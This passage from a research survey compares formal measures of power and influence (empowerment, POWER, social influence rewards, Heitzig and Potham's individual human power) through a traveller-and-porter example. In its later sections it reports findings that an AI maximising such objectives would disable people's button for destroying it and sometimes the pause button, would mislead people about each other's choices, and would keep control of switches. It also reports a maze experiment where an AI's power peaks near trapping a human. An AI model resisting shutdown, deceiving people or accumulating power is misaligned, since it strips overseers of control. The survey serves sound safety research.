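Suppose both porters pull the bolt whenever somebody asks, and it sticks one time in ten. The willing porter gets a reward of 1 for pulling it and 0 for refusing. The porter who fears dismissal would rather rest, so he gets −1 for pulling it, but he would lose his job and get −10 for refusing. Both do best by pulling. These are different games, but the three steps turn them into the same decision process, with the same states, actions for the traveller and probabilities. Replacing the porter with a lock that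 works nine times in ten also gives this process, without any averaging.

Some measures of the traveller's power depend only on these states, actions and probabilities, and on settings the researcher chooses in advance, such as a time horizon or a distribution over goals. These inputs are identical for the lock, the willing porter and the porter who fears dismissal, so any such measure gives all three gates the same number. Empowerment, AUP's penalty and POWER are all measures of this kind.

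Adding a state for the porter's dismissal would not help, because both porters always pull the bolt and the probability of a dismissal is therefore zero at either gate. Nobody has to carry out a threat that works, so it does not show up in what happens.

### Changing the porter's mind

Dowding's test varies the porter's preferences. If the porter comes to dislike opening the gate, one who had been opening it willingly stops, while one who would lose his job for refusing continues. For a traveller who can only ask or keep quiet, the change reduces empowerment at the willing porter's gate from 0.76 bits to zero and POWER from 0.65 to 0.5.

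*A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Goerlach and Motz, 2024) uses a similar principle, that a player's influence depends on how much changes in that player's preferences affect the outcome. By this principle, the willing porter has a good deal of influence over the gate, while the threatened porter has none as long as he wants to keep his job.

So the test separates consent from constraint, but it doesn't separate a constrained person from a thing, because the lock and the threatened porter both behave the same way regardless. The earlier calculation with four kinds of porter did separate them, but only because half of those porters didn't care about their jobs. That difference shrinks as the threat gets worse, because the more completely a threat controls somebody, the more that person behaves like a lock. Suppose the porter's dislike of opening the gate is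 equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and he loses L if he refuses. He opens the gate if his dislike is smaller than L. When L is 5, he opens it for half of his possible preferences, and when L is 10, he opens it for all of them. When L is 100, he still opens it for all of them, although he has ten times as much to lose.

Another test is to assume that the porter will respond in the least favourable way. Engineers who use robust control plan for the worst response their model allows, and Garrido-Merchán explains why this is equivalent to a game against an opponent who wants the planner to fail. The chances of getting in on request under each test are as follows.

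| Gate | Porter as he is | Porter who would rather refuse | Porter who refuses at any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Willing porter | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Porter who fears dismissal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Each gate now has its own pattern in the table. But filling in the last column requires a list of what the porter could do, which the one-agent model no longer contains. The table would also be the same if the porter risked losing a week's wages instead of his job, as long as that was enough to make him obey.

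To record that difference, a measure needs a term for what the person loses by refusing:

cost of refusing = value to him of refusing without the threat − value to him of refusing with it

This is close to Harsanyi's cost of noncompliance, and it has no meaning for the lock, because nothing is of value to a lock. A porter's rewards show how he ranks his own prospects, and multiplying them all by ten would not change that ranking. A researcher can therefore say that dismissal is worse for him than a fine, but needs a further assumption to say that dismissal is worse for him than for another porter.

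### What the measures do register

Control over people usually raises both empowerment and POWER. Suppose the porter has always ignored the traveller, whose empowerment is therefore zero and whose POWER is 0.5. If the traveller becomes able to have him dismissed for refusing, empowerment rises to 0.76 bits and POWER to 0.65. An engineer who penalised every such rise would discourage the threat without having to define a threat, which is useful because definitions of coercion are hard to write and easy to get around. But the same penalty applies to befriending the porter or mending a broken lock, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer those methods to threats.

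Gaining control of a person also doesn't raise the agent's empowerment if the agent could already get the outcome some other way. A traveller with a perfect key can open or shut the gate, which gives him one bit of empowerment. If he then gains control of the porter, he still has one bit, because the gate can still only be open or shut.

Including the porter's actions in the state solves this, as it did in the comparison of two AI systems that set switches. The traveller can now bring about a shut gate, a gate he has opened himself while the porter rests, or a gate the porter has opened. These three results give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Recording such differences could change the score a lot for an AI system that has many ways of getting what it wants. But the extra 0.58 bits would be the same if a motor pulled the bolt and the model recorded whether it was running. Letting the traveller dismiss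 the porter on a whim would raise the score again, but so would letting him unscrew a lock.

### When people do not stand still

These calculations assume that the porter's policy stays the same. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) notes that the averaged one-agent model is well defined only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. Garrido-Merchán points out that this condition fails in every training run where several agents learn at once. The probabilities then change while the agent is still learning them, and the usual guarantee that it will find the best policy no longer applies.

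Memory causes a milder problem. If the porter loses a little patience with each request, the number of past requests affects what he does next, so the state has to include it. The reduction is still exact if the state includes everything the others remember. But an agent that cannot observe their memories has to act without knowing the full state, which is a harder problem.

Resistance matters more for power. Suppose a traveller comes to the gate on 20 successive days. With the willing porter, who likes his job, he can expect to get in on 18 of them. The threatened porter behaves identically on the first day, but he is looking for other work, and at the end of each day there is a one in twenty chance that he finds it and leaves the gate shut for good. The traveller can then expect to get in on

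0.9 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁹) ≈ 11.5 days

A researcher who assumed that both porters would keep following their first-day policies would predict 18 days for both, and would be wrong only about the porter who wants to escape. The reason a person complies can therefore affect even the traveller's power-to. A model with a state for the porter's departure would capture this effect, but only as an inconvenience to the traveller. If the porter could never leave, the model would again predict the full 18 days for the traveller.

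People also bargain. A porter who learns that the traveller has no other way in may start charging to open the gate. Observations from before he learned this would then overstate what the traveller can get for free.

Holding others' behavior fixed can also make an agent look weaker than it is. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents who share a reward each choose A, B or C. They get 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. If one chooses A and the other B, they lose 20, and any other mismatch gives zero. While an agent's partner is still choosing at random, A is worth −3.33 on average, B −4.67 and C 1.33. If both agents learn from these averages, they settle on C and get 4 instead of the 10 they could have had. Their power with each other depends on each being able to count on the other's choice, which neither can do while the other chooses at random.

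### POWER for several players

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave each player a POWER score of its own. They considered games in which everybody moves once and each player's goal comes from some known spread of goals. A player's POWER is

POWER(i) = average over i's possible goals of the best expected reward i could get, given the others' strategies

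Their theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so one player's gain is always somebody else's loss. In these games the players' POWER scores add up to at least c, because the best a player could get is never less than what the player does get, and what the players get adds up to c. The scores add up to exactly c at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone, and to more than c otherwise.

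In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and the other gets it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player already gets 1 and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both toss fair coins, neither can expect more than 0.5 whatever they do, so the total falls to 1.

Total POWER is larger when people play badly because, as Stavrianos explains, a player who improves takes away the others' chance to exploit that player's mistakes. He adds that power should become scarcer as agents become more capable. But the players could not all use the total. Two beginners at chess may each be in a position to win, but only one will. The constant-sum assumption also means that one player's gain is always another's loss, whereas most dealings between people and AI systems leave room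 for both to gain. Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical rewards, the total equals the sum of what each could get in the best case, but he doesn't prove it. Turner has since added a note to the post warning that it treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception about how training works.

This definition applies the reduction once for each player, so the traveller's score is still 0.65 with either porter. Also calculating the porter's POWER is not enough to reveal the threat. When asked, a threatened porter can open the gate and keep his job or refuse and lose it. A porter under no threat can also open or refuse, but he keeps his job either way. Both choose between two outcomes, and if their rewards for these outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, both have a POWER of 2/3. The threat lowers the porter's score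 only if the researcher also assumes that porters generally want to keep their jobs.

### A human and an AI in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) went further than the theorem by running experiments with a simulated human and a simulated AI in a maze of 31 cells. They first trained the human on many random goals while the AI moved at random. Then they froze the human's policies and trained the AI against them, on the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed by comparison. The human's goals and the AI's goals were unrelated. Finally, they calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions and checked whether the two scores rose and fell together.

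| Agents' discount factor | Correlation if they can share a cell | Correlation if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlations were all negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Forbidding the agents to share a cell made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost POWER by standing next to each other. It made far-sighted agents more opposed, because one could trap the other. In the maze, the far-sighted AI had its highest POWER two steps away from being able to shut the human in a dead-end corridor. This option appeared quite suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

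This experiment is the best evidence for the view that measures of power-to capture control over people. The AI's POWER peaked where it trapped the human, although nobody told it that trapping someone was useful. But the setup helps to produce this result. Each goal assigns a separate random reward to every *pair* of positions, so whenever one agent moves, the other faces a new set of rewards. The human's position therefore directly affects the AI's reward, and the two agents interfere with each other even when they can pass through each other. The human also follows policies learned before the AI was trained and never adapts to being blocked. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on examples rather than a systematic study.

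If a cleaning machine had moved through the maze exactly as the human did, the AI's POWER would have peaked in the same places. The sign that a person lost something is the human's own score, which was low in the cells where the AI could trap him.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power without assigning it a number. His definition uses *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to the possible final outcomes. One position gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every lottery that the other does and at least one more. A traveller at the lock can give himself any chance of getting in from 0 to 0.9 by deciding how often to ask. At the gate that opens half the time anyway, he can have any chance from 0.5 to 0.9. The lock offers all of these chances and more, so it gives him more power,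 whichever side of the gate he wants to be on.

Many positions cannot be ranked in this way. If another gate let the traveller choose any chance from 0.05 to 0.95, it would be better than the lock for getting in and worse for staying out. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. A single POWER score must rank one position higher or rank them equally, so it depends on an assumption about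 which kind of agent is more common.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which is at least as good as any other position for every goal. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza are all so meek that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. This again reduces the group to a one-agent model, because it holds the other friends' deference fixed while asking what one friend could get. If two of them asked for different toppings at once, at least one would turn out not to have absolute power. And if the group deferred to one man because he was violent, he would have no more power over the toppings than each of the meek friends had.

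Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means disempowering others. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, because I can get my way only if you cannot prevent it. The theorem about constant-sum games supports this in the extreme case, and the maze supports it in one world. Turner argues informally that we should expect it more widely because resources are limited, so AI agents with badly specified goals will take them from people. That is plausible for land and electricity but less so for information, which Tarsney counts as a source of power because free information can only add to the lotteries available. For example, a traveller who learns where a river is shallow can cross it without making it harder for anyone else to cross.

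One agent can have dangerous power over the others even when they all share a goal. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis warn that when agents are trained only to succeed at a common task, one of them can end up able to ruin the result for all by failing or turning hostile.

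## Measuring one agent's influence on another's behaviour

AI researchers have used the mathematics of empowerment to derive two measures that include a second agent. *Transfer empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's observations. The *social influence reward* measures how much an agent's latest action changed what another agent did.

### A robot that a person can steer

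Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, looked for a formal substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Words like "harm" are too ambiguous to program, so they proposed that a robot should maximise three capacities instead. Its own empowerment stands in for self-preservation, and the human's empowerment for protection. For obedience they used transfer empowerment from the human to the robot:

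E(human → robot) = max I(human's next n actions; robot's observation after n steps)

As in ordinary empowerment, the maximum is over every way of choosing the actions. Only the receiver is different.

In one simulation, a robot switched off whenever a person came within a set distance. Transfer empowerment was higher in a ring around the person at that distance, because there the person could stop the robot by stepping forward or leave it running by stepping back. A robot that maximised this quantity would tend to stay where somebody could stop it. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them. Transfer empowerment was highest where the robot had a clear view of the person but was not close enough to be switched off.

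The second robot adds to the person's control by reacting consistently, so people can learn gestures that steer it. The reaction doesn't have to be the one they intended. A robot that always turned left when somebody pointed right would score as well as one that always turned right, just as the contrary porter gives the traveller as much empowerment as the other porters do.

Salge and Polani prefer rewarding a robot for a person's influence over it to rewarding it for its influence over the person. In the shutdown simulation, the person gained control over the robot's position in exactly the area where the robot's empowerment began to fall. They conclude that control of a shared variable is a limited resource, and that rewarding a robot for influence over a person could give it a reason to take control away from that person.

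An agent can also reduce another's control without being rewarded for influencing it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each trying to maximise control over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one back through the tendon. When they were about equally strong, both could stand upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated the other. The model treats the other pendulum's actions as noise, so it does not separately measure the stronger one's hold over the weaker. The paper leaves measuring influence over others to future work.

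### Hearing a request and acting on it

Transfer empowerment measures how much one agent can affect what another agent senses. A measure of power-over also has to capture the effect on what the other agent does. Suppose a traveller can either ask a porter to open a gate or stay silent, and the porter hears every request but never opens the gate. The traveller's transfer empowerment is one bit, even though he has no influence on what the porter does.

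The choice of sensors also matters because, if a person and a robot could both observe the whole world, they would receive the same information, and transfer empowerment would equal the person's ordinary empowerment. Salge and Polani avoid this by having each agent sense only its own position. To measure power over a person, a researcher can use that person's actions, instead of sensor readings, as the channel's output.

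### Companions and villains

Game designers have used transfer empowerment in the direction that Salge and Polani warn against. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a computer-controlled companion for the player of a dungeon game. On each turn it chose the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment from companion to player

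This rule is called coupled empowerment maximisation. Without instructions about how to help, the companion shot enemies who threatened the player and avoided squares where it would block the player. The transfer term made it follow the player through narrow corridors, which it would otherwise have avoided because it had few possible moves there.

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) used the same approach to create an enemy. It gave the player's empowerment a weight of −0.5 but kept a positive weight on transfer empowerment, since an enemy must also be able to affect the player. When the enemy could heal the player, it pushed the player into lava and then healed them just enough to prevent death, but not enough for them to escape. Controlling the player added to the enemy's own empowerment. With less weight on its own empowerment, the enemy let the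 player die.

The researchers judged these behaviours by watching a few scenarios they had designed, so the results don't show how often such behaviour would appear in other games. But they do show that an agent can seek influence over someone to help or to harm them. The difference between the companion and the villain was the sign on the player's own empowerment.

### Rewarding agents for influence

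Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents a bonus for changing what other agents do. After an agent acts, the program calculates how another agent would have responded to each action the first might have taken. It averages these responses, weighting each alternative by how likely the first agent was to choose it. The bonus is the difference between the response to the actual action and this average:

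influence of an action = Σ P(response | action) × log₂ [P(response | action) / P(response)]

P(response) is the response's average probability, and the sum is over the possible responses. If there are several other agents, the program adds up the influence on each.

Suppose the traveller asks half the time. The porter opens the gate with probability 0.9 after a request and 0.45 on average, so a request scores 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.45) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.55), or about 0.65 bits. Silence scores log₂(1/0.55), or about 0.86 bits, because the porter then always leaves the gate shut. The average is 0.76 bits. Jaques and colleagues show that this average always equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, and they call their reward a social form of empowerment.

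The experiments used two games in which five agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by leaving others to clean the river or hold back from picking apples.

The experiments used three versions of the bonus. In the basic version, the agents that received the bonus acted first, and the others could see what they did. In the second, agents sent each other symbols and earned the bonus for influential messages. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others and used its predictions to calculate its own bonus, so training did not need access to the other agents' networks. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

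| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no bonus | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence calculated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than standard training, and each beat the earlier method in one of the two games. These results are for the best settings the researchers found and exclude Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples.

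One agent's behaviour in Cleanup shows how the bonus could encourage cooperation. The agent moved only when it was going to collect an apple, so the others could tell from its movements that there were apples they couldn't see. In a simpler test, an agent could release another from a box or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. Agents with standard training never opened the box, while an agent trained with the bonus opened it in 88% of runs. The bonus might well have rewarded locking the other agent in too, since that also changes its behaviour, at least until the confined agent had no responses left to change.

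### Threats are useful information

Jaques and colleagues accept that one agent can influence another uncooperatively, but they argue that this problem does not arise with messages. A listener can ignore a message and learns only from the game's rewards, so it will respond only if the message helps it earn more. As evidence, they report that across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more often tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

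This argument doesn't rule out threats, because a credible threat is useful information. Suppose again that the porter loses 1 if he opens the gate and 10 if he loses his job. A porter who heeds the threat ends up 9 better off than one who ignores it. Among threatened porters, those who were influenced more would therefore also earn more. To find out whether the influence benefited them, we would have to compare them with porters nobody threatened. Agents in Cleanup and Harvest have a way to threaten each other, since one can give up 1 reward to fine another 50. An agent would have had good reason to heed a symbol that reliably came before a fine.

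The paper also points out that its agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence over time. Repeated meetings discourage empty threats for the same reason, but they make real threats more credible.

### An officer who gives no orders

Suppose an officer can order a soldier to walk north, south, east or west, or can say nothing, in which case the soldier stays put. If the soldier always obeys, the channel from the officer to the soldier has a capacity of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. But by Jaques and colleagues' formula, the officer has zero influence if he always stays silent or always orders the soldier north, because the soldier's response then never differs from the average. The formula therefore misses power that the officer doesn't use or always uses in the same way.

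The same thing happens at the gate, where the traveller's average influence on the porter depends on how often he asks.

| How often the traveller asks | Influence of asking, in bits | Influence of silence | Average influence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 time in 100 | 5.65 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 46 times in 100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Half the time | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
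| Always | 0 | – | 0 | 0.76 |

Using average influence to measure power would commit the exercise fallacy. Jaques and colleagues proposed it for training, where it is useful that the measure depends on an agent's habits. A traveller who rarely asks gets a much larger bonus for asking than for staying silent, so training pushes him to ask more often. The two bonuses are equal when he asks about 46% of the time, which is also the mixture that achieves the channel's capacity. An agent that learned well from this bonus alone would therefore end up exercising all the influence it could. But an AI system trained for some other purpose may have a lot of influence it never uses, and its average influence would not reveal this.

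Potential empowerment would reveal what a system could do after some retraining. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes a recent version that takes the maximum over a class of agents. A researcher could include in that class every version of the system that the retraining might produce.

Newer influence rewards differ in which alternative actions they consider. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action's effect with the average effect under the agent's current policy, so an officer who was certain to stay silent would still score zero. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, draw alternatives from all the actions open to the agent, however unlikely it is to take them. Their method would give the officer's silence a high score, because almost any order would have sent the soldier somewhere else.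 Dahl's formula has the same advantage, since it does not depend on how often A acts.

Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to solve two other problems. Influence can take several steps to show, and it can do harm. In a simulated hunt, for example, a predator that steps aside may help its teammate catch the prey later. One that cuts across its teammate's path has a lot of influence but spoils the chase. Their method predicts where an agent's teammates will be over the next few steps, with and without its action, and multiplies the difference by a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the team is doing better than expected.

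Agents trained this way won 86% of battles on six maps from the strategy game StarCraft, compared with 78% for the best earlier method and 73% for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. On three of the maps, removing the multiplier reduced the win rate from 89% to 84%. This is good evidence that even teammates can influence each other in harmful ways. But the multiplier works because the whole team shares one reward. The traveller and the porter have no shared reward, so if the test measured only the traveller's success, a threat that got him through the gate would pass.

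### Influence or responsiveness

One agent may score high on influence over another because it controls the other or because the other pays close attention to it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as the extent to which its observations shape its actions, and proves that this equals the empowerment of the agent's environment. If we treat a nurse as the agent and a patient as part of her environment, the patient's influence on her contributes to her plasticity. When she adjusts her work to everything the patient tells her, the patient's influence score is high, though we would not normally say that the patient controls her.

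Calculating influence in both directions helps a little. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) describes agents rewarded both for influencing each other and for being influenced. A researcher who accepted Baumann and Cramer's view that power-over requires inequality would subtract the two scores instead of adding them. Two friends in conversation would then score close to zero. But the willing porter responds to the traveller and asks for nothing in return, so the difference would be as large as for a porter under threat.

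### Telling, asking and threatening

At the gate, the channel from the traveller's request to the porter's action carries about 0.76 bits for both porters. The lock has no such channel because it takes no actions. This measure therefore separates the traveller's influence over a person from his control of a mechanism, which ordinary empowerment and POWER do not. But it does so only because the researcher has decided that the porter is an agent and the lock is not. The same formula would also give 0.76 bits if it were applied to the movements of the lock's bolt. The decision is easy for an ordinary lock and harder for one that an AI system operates.

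The number also doesn't depend on what the traveller says to the porter. He might tell the porter that the porter's daughter is waiting outside, ask for a favour, or threaten to have him dismissed. If the porter opens the gate nine times in ten after hearing the message and never otherwise, the channel carries 0.76 bits in all three cases. Adding the porter's loss from refusing would distinguish the favour from the threat, but not necessarily the threat from the news. A porter who ignores the news leaves his daughter out in the rain, and he may mind that more than losing his job. The threat still differs from the news because the traveller would cause the dismissal himself, while he only reports that the daughter is waiting.

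## Measuring what people can still achieve around an AI

A threat takes an option away from the porter, so it should show up in a measure of what he himself can achieve. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have proposed such a measure as an objective for AI systems. The AI estimates how likely each person would be to attain each of many possible goals, given how it and everyone else will behave, and tries to keep those chances high. Heitzig and Potham set out the first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a simpler one from axioms in August 2026.

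### From goals to individual power

In the 2026 version, a goal is a set of states of the world that would satisfy it, such as all the states in which the gate is open. The AI doesn't try to guess which goal a person really has. For every goal g on a list, it calculates how capable the person would be of attaining g if they pursued it:

C(g) = 1 if the present state satisfies g, and otherwise γ × the average of C(g) at the next step

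C(g) is therefore the chance of attaining the goal, reduced a little for delay by the discount factor γ. The average depends on a model of how the person would act, mistakes included, and on how the AI and other people will behave. *Individual human power* combines these chances into one number of bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Someone who can secure any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. Three of the axioms largely determine this formula.

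*Neutrality* means that only the chances of achieving goals matter, not which goals they are. Empowerment has the same weakness, since being able to choose the wallpaper counts as much as being able to eat. Heitzig and Potham say that an AI could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, but it would then need a good estimate of those likelihoods.

*Additivity* means that power in unconnected parts of life adds up. If a person can secure either of two goals at work (1 bit) and any of four at home (2 bits), they can secure any of eight combinations, and the base-2 logarithm of eight is 3 bits.

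*Preference for reliability* means that a few dependable options are better than many doubtful ones. Suppose Ann can choose between two certain outcomes, while Ben can choose between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes in total. With ζ = 1, both would score 1 bit, because 2 × 1 and 4 × ½ both equal 2. The axiom requires ζ to be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, which leaves Ann at 1 bit and gives Ben log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

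With this choice, a prisoner who is certain to stay locked up can score higher than one who might be released. If the two goals are being in prison and being free, the first prisoner scores log₂(1 + 0) = 0. A prisoner whose release depends on a coin toss scores log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1, although most prisoners would prefer the coin toss. The formula cannot reflect that preference because it treats the two goals equally.

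### The porter's own score

Suppose the bolt on the gate always works and the porter has two possible goals. In both he keeps his job, with the gate open in one and shut in the other. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, his individual power is as follows.

| If the porter refuses | Chance of gate open, job kept | Chance of gate shut, job kept | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps his job | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
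| He loses it half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 bits |
| He always loses it | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The traveller's empowerment and POWER are the same whether or not he can have the porter dismissed, so only the porter's score reflects the constraint on the porter. It does so even if nobody ever dismisses him, because the calculation includes the case where the porter tries to keep the gate shut and loses his job.

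Discounting hardly changes the result. If the porter reaches his goal one step later and γ is 0.99, he has 0.97 bits without the threat and −0.03 bits with it, so the threat still removes exactly 1 bit.

The list of goals matters much more. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 axioms require every possible state to satisfy at least one goal, and neither of the porter's goals covers the state in which he has lost his job. If we add "gate shut, job lost" as a third goal, the porter can secure two goals, and so has 1 bit, with or without the threat. If we instead add a goal that every state satisfies, he has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, without the threat and 1 bit with it. Both lists meet the requirement, but the threat lowers his score only with the second.

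Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen list can distort the measure and that someone could manipulate it. They suggest an alternative that treats every state as its own goal, but this would give the two porters equal scores again. The threat affects the scores only if the goals reflect what porters care about, as with the porter's own POWER.

Individual power also doesn't measure how much the porter would lose. A threat to fine him a day's wages would not affect his score if both goals mention only his job. If they also required him to keep his wages, a guaranteed fine would lower his score by 1 bit, the same as guaranteed dismissal. Harsanyi's cost of noncompliance would distinguish these two threats.

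### Combining people's power

The AI then combines everybody's individual power into a total:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ determines how strongly the total penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, the total is 0.68 for one person with 3 bits and another with 1 bit, and 1 for two people with 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that penalises inequality because their main worry is that AI will disempower people. Simply adding up individual scores would let an AI make a powerful person more powerful while leaving somebody with very few options worse off.

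The formula penalizes the loss of a person's last choice especially heavily. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, their total is 0. If one of them then falls to 0 bits, the total becomes negative no matter how much the other gains.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. If three people have 1 bit each and one loses it, the total rises if the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. With a hundred others, a gain of about 0.015 bits each is enough. Heitzig and Potham prove that one person's loss of their last bit outweighs any gains to k others who also start with 1 bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. The AI's objective would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

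A further formula covers the future:

L = −log₂ of the average over possible futures of (Σ γᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ

Here the sum runs over time steps t, and γ is the AI's own discount factor. The settings η and ρ make the AI avoid both large swings in people's power over time and uncertainty about how much power they will have. The more an action raises L, the more likely the AI is to take it, but the AI doesn't always take the highest-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham want the AI to choose this way because their formulas will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that pushed L as high as possible might sacrifice those aspects.

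### What an AI with this objective would do

The 2025 experiments put a simulated robot and person in a small gridworld, where a locked door stood between the person and the cell they wanted to reach. Any open cell could be the person's goal, and the robot was not told which. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without that information. Because the world contained only one person, the experiments could not test how the AI would handle conflicts or inequality between people.

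Heitzig and Potham also worked out what the AI would do in several simple situations. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make mistakes. Suppose someone faced with k options picks the one they want with probability 20/(19 + k), which is 95% for two options but only 17% for 100. Their individual power is highest with 19 options, at about 2.4 bits. With 100 options it falls to 1.5 bits, while their empowerment rises to 6.6 bits.

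The AI would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, asking once raises C(g) from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower C(g) slightly, because the delay would reduce it more than the extra check would raise it.

The results on switching the AI off are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham let an AI control whether people could use two buttons, one that paused it and one that destroyed it. In most cases the AI enabled the pause button and disabled the other, because destroying the AI would permanently end its help. In one calculation, where a person had 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, the AI also disabled the pause button if it expected to be paused more than about one time in eleven.

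The AI might also deceive people. In another example, two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Each has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal if both cooperate and 1/6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, so the AI can get both to cooperate by making each believe that the other will defect. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total is then −1.8. If they correctly predicted each other's choices, one would defect and the other cooperate, for a lower total of −3.3, so the AI prefers to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs, but their formulas don't include one.

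### Power-to in people's hands

As that example shows, an AI can raise people's individual power by controlling what they believe. This is possible because individual human power measures power-to. It differs from POWER and ordinary uses of empowerment in whose power-to it measures. A low score doesn't show what caused it. The porter would have 0 bits if broken hinges kept the gate from shutting, just as he does under the threat.

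A high score doesn't show that a person is independent either. Someone whose AI assistant carries out every request may have a great deal of individual power, even if they could do almost nothing without the assistant. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down or become corrupted at any step, which would give it a reason to leave people able to cope without it. A stricter measure would count only what people could achieve no matter how the AI behaved.

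The formulas also leave out the AI's own power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, an AI opens a series of boxes containing switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. The AI hands over the switches with labels that people can read. It keeps the rest, because handing those over would take time and not help anyone. People gain power at every step, but the AI gains more.

### Why more empowerment may not help

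A designer might hope to avoid choosing a list of goals by having the AI increase people's empowerment instead. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, worked out how the two measures are related. They connect them through *goal revelation*, which is how many bits an observer can learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

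floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

To derive the floor, suppose that a person is equally likely to have any of N goals and that no course of events can satisfy more than one of them. An observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came about. This guess is right with a probability of at least 2^I / N, so the error rate e is at most 1 − 2^I / N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone who guesses this well can still be. With H(e) for the entropy of an event of probability e, the floor is

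log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

For the porter under no threat, N is 2 and I is 1, so e is 0 and the floor is 1 bit. For the threatened porter, I is 0, so e is ½ and the floor is 0 bits.

The upper limit holds because a person's goal can affect events only through their actions, and empowerment is the most information those actions could carry. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that covers the whole course of events and lets the person react as they unfold.

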